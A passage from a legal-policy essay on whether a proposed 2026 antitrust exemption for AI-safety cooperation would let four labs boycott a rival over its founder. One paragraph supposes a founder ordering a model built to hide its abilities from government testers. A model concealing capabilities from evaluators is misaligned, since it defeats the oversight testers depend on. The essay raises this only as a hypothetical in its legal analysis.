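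The bill would give broader protection than the agencies could. Its exemption would apply to private suits and, because the bill uses the 2015 act's definition of antitrust law, to state antitrust laws that are consistent with the federal ones. But E could still seek triple damages for anything A to D did outside the exemption.

The bill's prospects are uncertain. The House version went to the Judiciary Committee on July 23, 2026, and does not appear to have advanced since (U.S. House of Representatives, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, 2026). Supporters have also tried a faster route through the annual defense bill, which Congress regards as must-pass legislation. Gold (2026) reported in September, in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, that senators had earlier secured a narrow exemption in that bill. Gold's word "sought" suggests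 that the provision did not last.

### Could X fit any of the covered risks?

Nothing on the list refers to an owner's character. Only the first and sixth risks concern ownership, and both depend on whether a covered nation owns, controls or directs an entity. If A to D had evidence that X took orders from the Chinese government, E could fall within the first. E would not fall within it if X were an American founder who frightened them for other reasons.

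The sixth risk doesn't cover A to D's fear of what X would do with access to a powerful model, because the access has to be unauthorized. X controls E and can authorize almost anyone, including X, to use its models. The sixth risk would cover poor security at E that let criminals steal a dangerous model. It would also cover systematic copying of A's models by E's staff, as long as the copying created a substantial risk of one of the listed harms.

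The fourth risk is that people lose control of AI, whereas A to D worry that X has too much control. X could still create that kind of risk by ordering engineers to build a model that hid its abilities from government testers. The testers would then be less able to evaluate the model, and the labs could share evidence of the order. The evidence would have to concern the model and its effect on the testers, so a psychologist's opinion that X was the sort of person who might give such an order would not be enough.

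A to D would probably rely most on the second risk. They could say that X plans to release a model that gives detailed help with biological weapons. If they had documents to prove it, the bill would let them share those documents with other labs and the government, and they would have a strong reason to do so. But A's own model might also give that help without its safeguards. The labs would have to show why the risk came from E's model, and the obvious remedy would be to add the missing safeguards.

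The promise by A to D to end the boycott once X left would make this defense much weaker. If X sold control to an investor who released the same model without safeguards, the boycott would end even though the danger of a biological attack was unchanged. If X instead kept control but canceled the release, the boycott would continue even though the danger was gone. The boycott would therefore depend on who controlled E and not on the weapon risk, so the labs could not easily prove that reducing the risk was their exclusive purpose.

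### The gap in the ban on boycotts

Like the 2015 act, the 2026 bill lists conduct that it does not permit, including boycotting. The 2015 list limits everything in the act, but the 2026 list limits only the protection for sharing information and assistance, so it does not apply to joint delays and limits. The bill's list also leaves out exchanging customer lists and plans for future competition. This is understandable, because labs that pool the names of suspicious accounts are exchanging customer lists, and labs that discuss a delay are discussing future plans.

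A to D's lawyers could argue that the gap lets them shut out E. The bill would protect agreements that limit the "development" or "training" of AI, and it does not specify whose AI. Almost any private company can be a party to such an agreement, not only a lab. A to D could therefore agree with three cloud providers to deny E computing power, send the Justice Department a notice about weapon risks, and claim that they were limiting the development of dangerous AI. Judges often assume that drafters who include a restriction in one clause and omit it from the next did so deliberately.

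E would have good counterarguments. The Supreme Court has repeatedly told judges to read antitrust exemptions narrowly. The bill protects a "coordinated delay or limitation", which sounds more like labs agreeing to restrict their own work than four labs restricting a fifth's. The sponsors' summary lists boycotts among the conduct that stays illegal and makes no exception for joint delays, though a judge would give it much less weight than the bill's text. A to D would also have to prove that their exclusive purpose was the one the bill requires, even though they stood to gain E's customers. E would probably win, but it might have to survive a year or more without computing power first.

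The drafters may have left boycotts out of this part on purpose. Just Security suggests that labs might slow distillation by releasing new models to trusted partners first. Labs that agreed to do this would be temporarily and jointly refusing to sell to everyone else, and a customer who had to wait might call that a boycott. A flat ban on boycotts could therefore defeat one of the bill's purposes. Congress could solve this more precisely by protecting only limits that companies place on their own models, and by excluding any agreement to single out a competitor or ask a supplier to stop serving one. Labs could then delay their own releases, but they could not use the delay provision against E.

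An earlier version had the same gap but stronger checks. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), which Latta offered in June, would have required notice to both the Justice Department and the FTC. Either agency could have ended the protection by determining that the companies lacked good faith or were otherwise "unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts". That version protected exchanges of information to coordinate delays. The July bill also protects "agreements", leaves out the FTC, and would require the attorney general to go to court for an injunction.

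This is a loss for E. Under the June text, it could have complained to two agencies, and a finding by either would have reopened its claim for damages. Under the July bill, it would have to either persuade the Justice Department to sue or bring its own case. E might not learn of the agreement until a cloud provider canceled its contract, because the department would have to keep the notice from the public and use it only in deciding whether to seek an injunction.

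The July bill has one check that suits this case well. Even if A to D proved their good faith and exclusive purpose, the attorney general could still get an injunction by showing that their conduct would probably increase the covered risks overall. Cutting off E might do that. E could look for computing power abroad or skip safety tests to raise money quickly, and without warnings from other labs it could be easier to steal from. Only the attorney general could raise this ground, so E could not use it to stop the boycott.

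### What Felstead and Amodei have asked for

Other proposals are even further from covering exclusion. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests amending the cooperative research act to cover limits on output when companies can show that the limits reduce a risk. The process would be transparent, temporary and open to review, and specific events, such as the discovery of a dangerous capability, would trigger it. Felstead also suggests a new exemption like the one in the 2015 act, and guidelines with safe harbors for safety research. In the meantime, the Justice Department could encourage labs to request business review letters.

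Felstead wants to protect kinds of collaboration ranging from joint testing to pauses in development, but not the exclusion of a competitor. A to D's plan would also fail the conditions he sets for a pause. Their boycott would end only if X gave in, and no outsider would review it. Its only trigger would be their opinion of X, whereas an auditor could check the trigger for a pause that began when a model failed a weapons test.

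OpenAI's charter, which Felstead discusses, does require a lab to judge a competitor's values. It commits OpenAI to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. Felstead thinks that carrying out this promise could become an illegal agreement to restrict output, and he points out that OpenAI has not defined a value-aligned project. The missing definition is the more serious problem for a boycott. If A to D agreed to help every value-aligned lab and then decided that only E did not qualify, they could exclude E without writing a rule against it.

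In September 2026, Amodei requested a narrow waiver for conversations about safety, not for excluding a rival. Lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies still questioned whether it would strengthen the largest firms, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. The industry's later requests may be broader. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes requests to Congress and federal regulators for a "broad exemption" that would allow a coordinated slowdown. OpenAI's Chris Lehane, who saw no need for a waiver, compared the labs' joint work to airlines' cooperation on safety, as NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety* reported.

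Part of Amodei's plan might make a boycott unnecessary. His first step, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, is for labs to let independent evaluators work inside them with access much like an employee's. Each lab could do this without any agreement with its competitors. If E accepted evaluators, they could report an order from X to skip a safety test, so A to D would no longer have to guess whether X gives such orders. Customers could take a refusal into account.

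### Why antitrust officials resist

Ferguson, the FTC chairman, said on September 15 that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that large companies were trying to protect themselves from challengers. He said he would be "deeply suspicious" of requests for an exemption. He was speaking about safety coordination in general, but his objection applies much more strongly to a boycott. Labs that slow down together might harm a new competitor as a side effect, while A to D would be trying to weaken a particular one.

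Two officials from the previous administration, whose approach to antitrust Ferguson has often criticized, reached a similar conclusion. Lina Khan, who led the FTC before him, said there was "no AI exemption from laws already on the books" and that those laws could deal with dangerous or unvetted products. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Antitrust Division, said AI companies did not need to coordinate to make their products safe, and that legitimate safety collaboration needed no exemption because antitrust law does not forbid it. Woodward also thought existing law left enough room for such collaboration, and promised a meeting to any frontier lab with a concern.

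For A to D, Woodward's offer may be the most useful of these statements. If they believe X is dangerous, they can take their evidence to the department without risking an antitrust claim. But the offer would not solve the problem, because the department has no power to remove a founder for being untrustworthy. Khan's answer would not solve it either. The laws she mentioned might let an agency act against a defective model after E had built it, but A to D fear that would be too late.

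These officials may also be too confident that labs have nothing to fear. Enforcers have an interest in keeping their discretion, which an exemption would reduce. Their assurances do not bind private plaintiffs, and the subscribers in *Buist* sued over the alleged slowdown three days after Ferguson spoke. That is a fair argument for clearer protection of jailbreak reports and joint tests, but not of a boycott, because its effect on E is what creates the legal risk. Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that even without a waiver, labs have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

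Business lawyers and academics have taken a similar view. In November 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published anonymous answers from a politically varied panel of antitrust experts. The Chamber, a business lobby, asked whether labs that agree to slow down for safety need special protection. Most of the panel opposed a formal exemption, and many of those wanted agency guidance. One member warned of "a long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards" in the name of safety. Another, citing *Professional Engineers*, objected to any approach that let agencies or courts trade competition for other social goals, because companies would soon ask them to consider many more. At least one was open to an exemption or guidance for explicit coordination.

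The panel was small and the Chamber did not say who wrote what, so its views are weak evidence of what antitrust experts think in general. Still, its members were considering a slowdown that would bind everyone who joined it, and it is hard to imagine them being more favorable to an agreement that put the whole burden on a competitor that had not joined.

Smaller companies and politicians on the left and right are also adding pressure. Senator Bernie Sanders and the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon have both called for immediate action on AI safety. They want the government to act, and if it did, labs might have less reason to judge one another.

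### The case for letting labs shun a dangerous founder

The best argument for an exemption starts from the lack of any public check on a founder's character. The people most likely to notice a problem are those who have worked with X, many of whom may now work at A to D. Antitrust law lets them warn the public and lobby Congress, but lobbying could take years. If X gained control of a powerful enough system in the meantime, no court could undo the result.

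Suppose A to D believe there is a 1% chance that X will cause a disaster costing $10 trillion. The expected loss is $100 billion, far more than the $2 billion a boycott would cost E or the $6 billion they would owe after trebling. They could argue that, on these figures, a law that stops them looks reckless.

The calculation leaves out whether the boycott would work. If it lowered the chance of disaster only from 1% to 0.99%, because X found other suppliers or started a new lab, the expected benefit would be $1 billion, half of E's loss. The labs also chose the 1% themselves. With a disaster that large, a lab could justify almost any boycott by assuming a probability too small for anyone to disprove. E could make the same calculation about A's chief executive and ask the cloud providers to drop A.

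These objections do not remove the concern. Someone who thinks the danger from a few founders is large and near could reasonably conclude that waiting for Congress is the greater risk. But that is a stronger reason to ask for a faster public process than to let X's competitors decide.

### What happens when the labs are wrong

Mistakes would probably be common, because dangerous founders are rare. Suppose that 5 of every 100 founders are dangerous, and that A to D correctly identify 80% of those but also wrongly suspect 10% of the harmless ones. They would shun 4 dangerous founders and about 10 harmless ones, so roughly 70% of the founders they shunned would be harmless. These rates are invented, but even a test much better than any now available would produce many mistakes when so few founders are dangerous.

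Even if A to D were honest, they would be poor judges of their own mistakes. They would gain customers by shunning any founder, even a harmless one, and would lose nothing by leaving the accusation in place. A public regulator can also make mistakes, but it would not gain E's hospital contracts by making them.

At present, if A to D made a mistake, E could sue them for three times its losses, and the labs know this before they act. An exemption would leave E to bear those losses, with no antitrust claim even if an investigation later cleared X. X would be worse off still, because a court could not easily get the 55% back from a buyer if X had sold it under pressure, and X would probably have had no antitrust claim even without the exemption.

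A company that asks a federal court for a preliminary injunction against a competitor must persuade a judge, and it must usually post security to pay the competitor if the injunction proves mistaken. Congress could set similar requirements for labs that wanted to cut off a rival in an emergency. The labs would have to bring a government official evidence of something the rival had done, such as stealing model weights or preparing to release a model that had failed a weapons test. The official could approve a restriction for perhaps 14 days while E prepared its answer. The restriction would cover only what created the danger, and the labs would pay E's actual losses if the official had been wrong to approve it.

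A rule like this could cover a few of the cases that worry A to D most, and it would burden them little if their evidence was good. It would not let them demand that X give up control. An official who approved a two-week limit on a model's release would have no reason to decide who should own the company, and the labs would have no reason to ask for that decision if the model was what they really feared.
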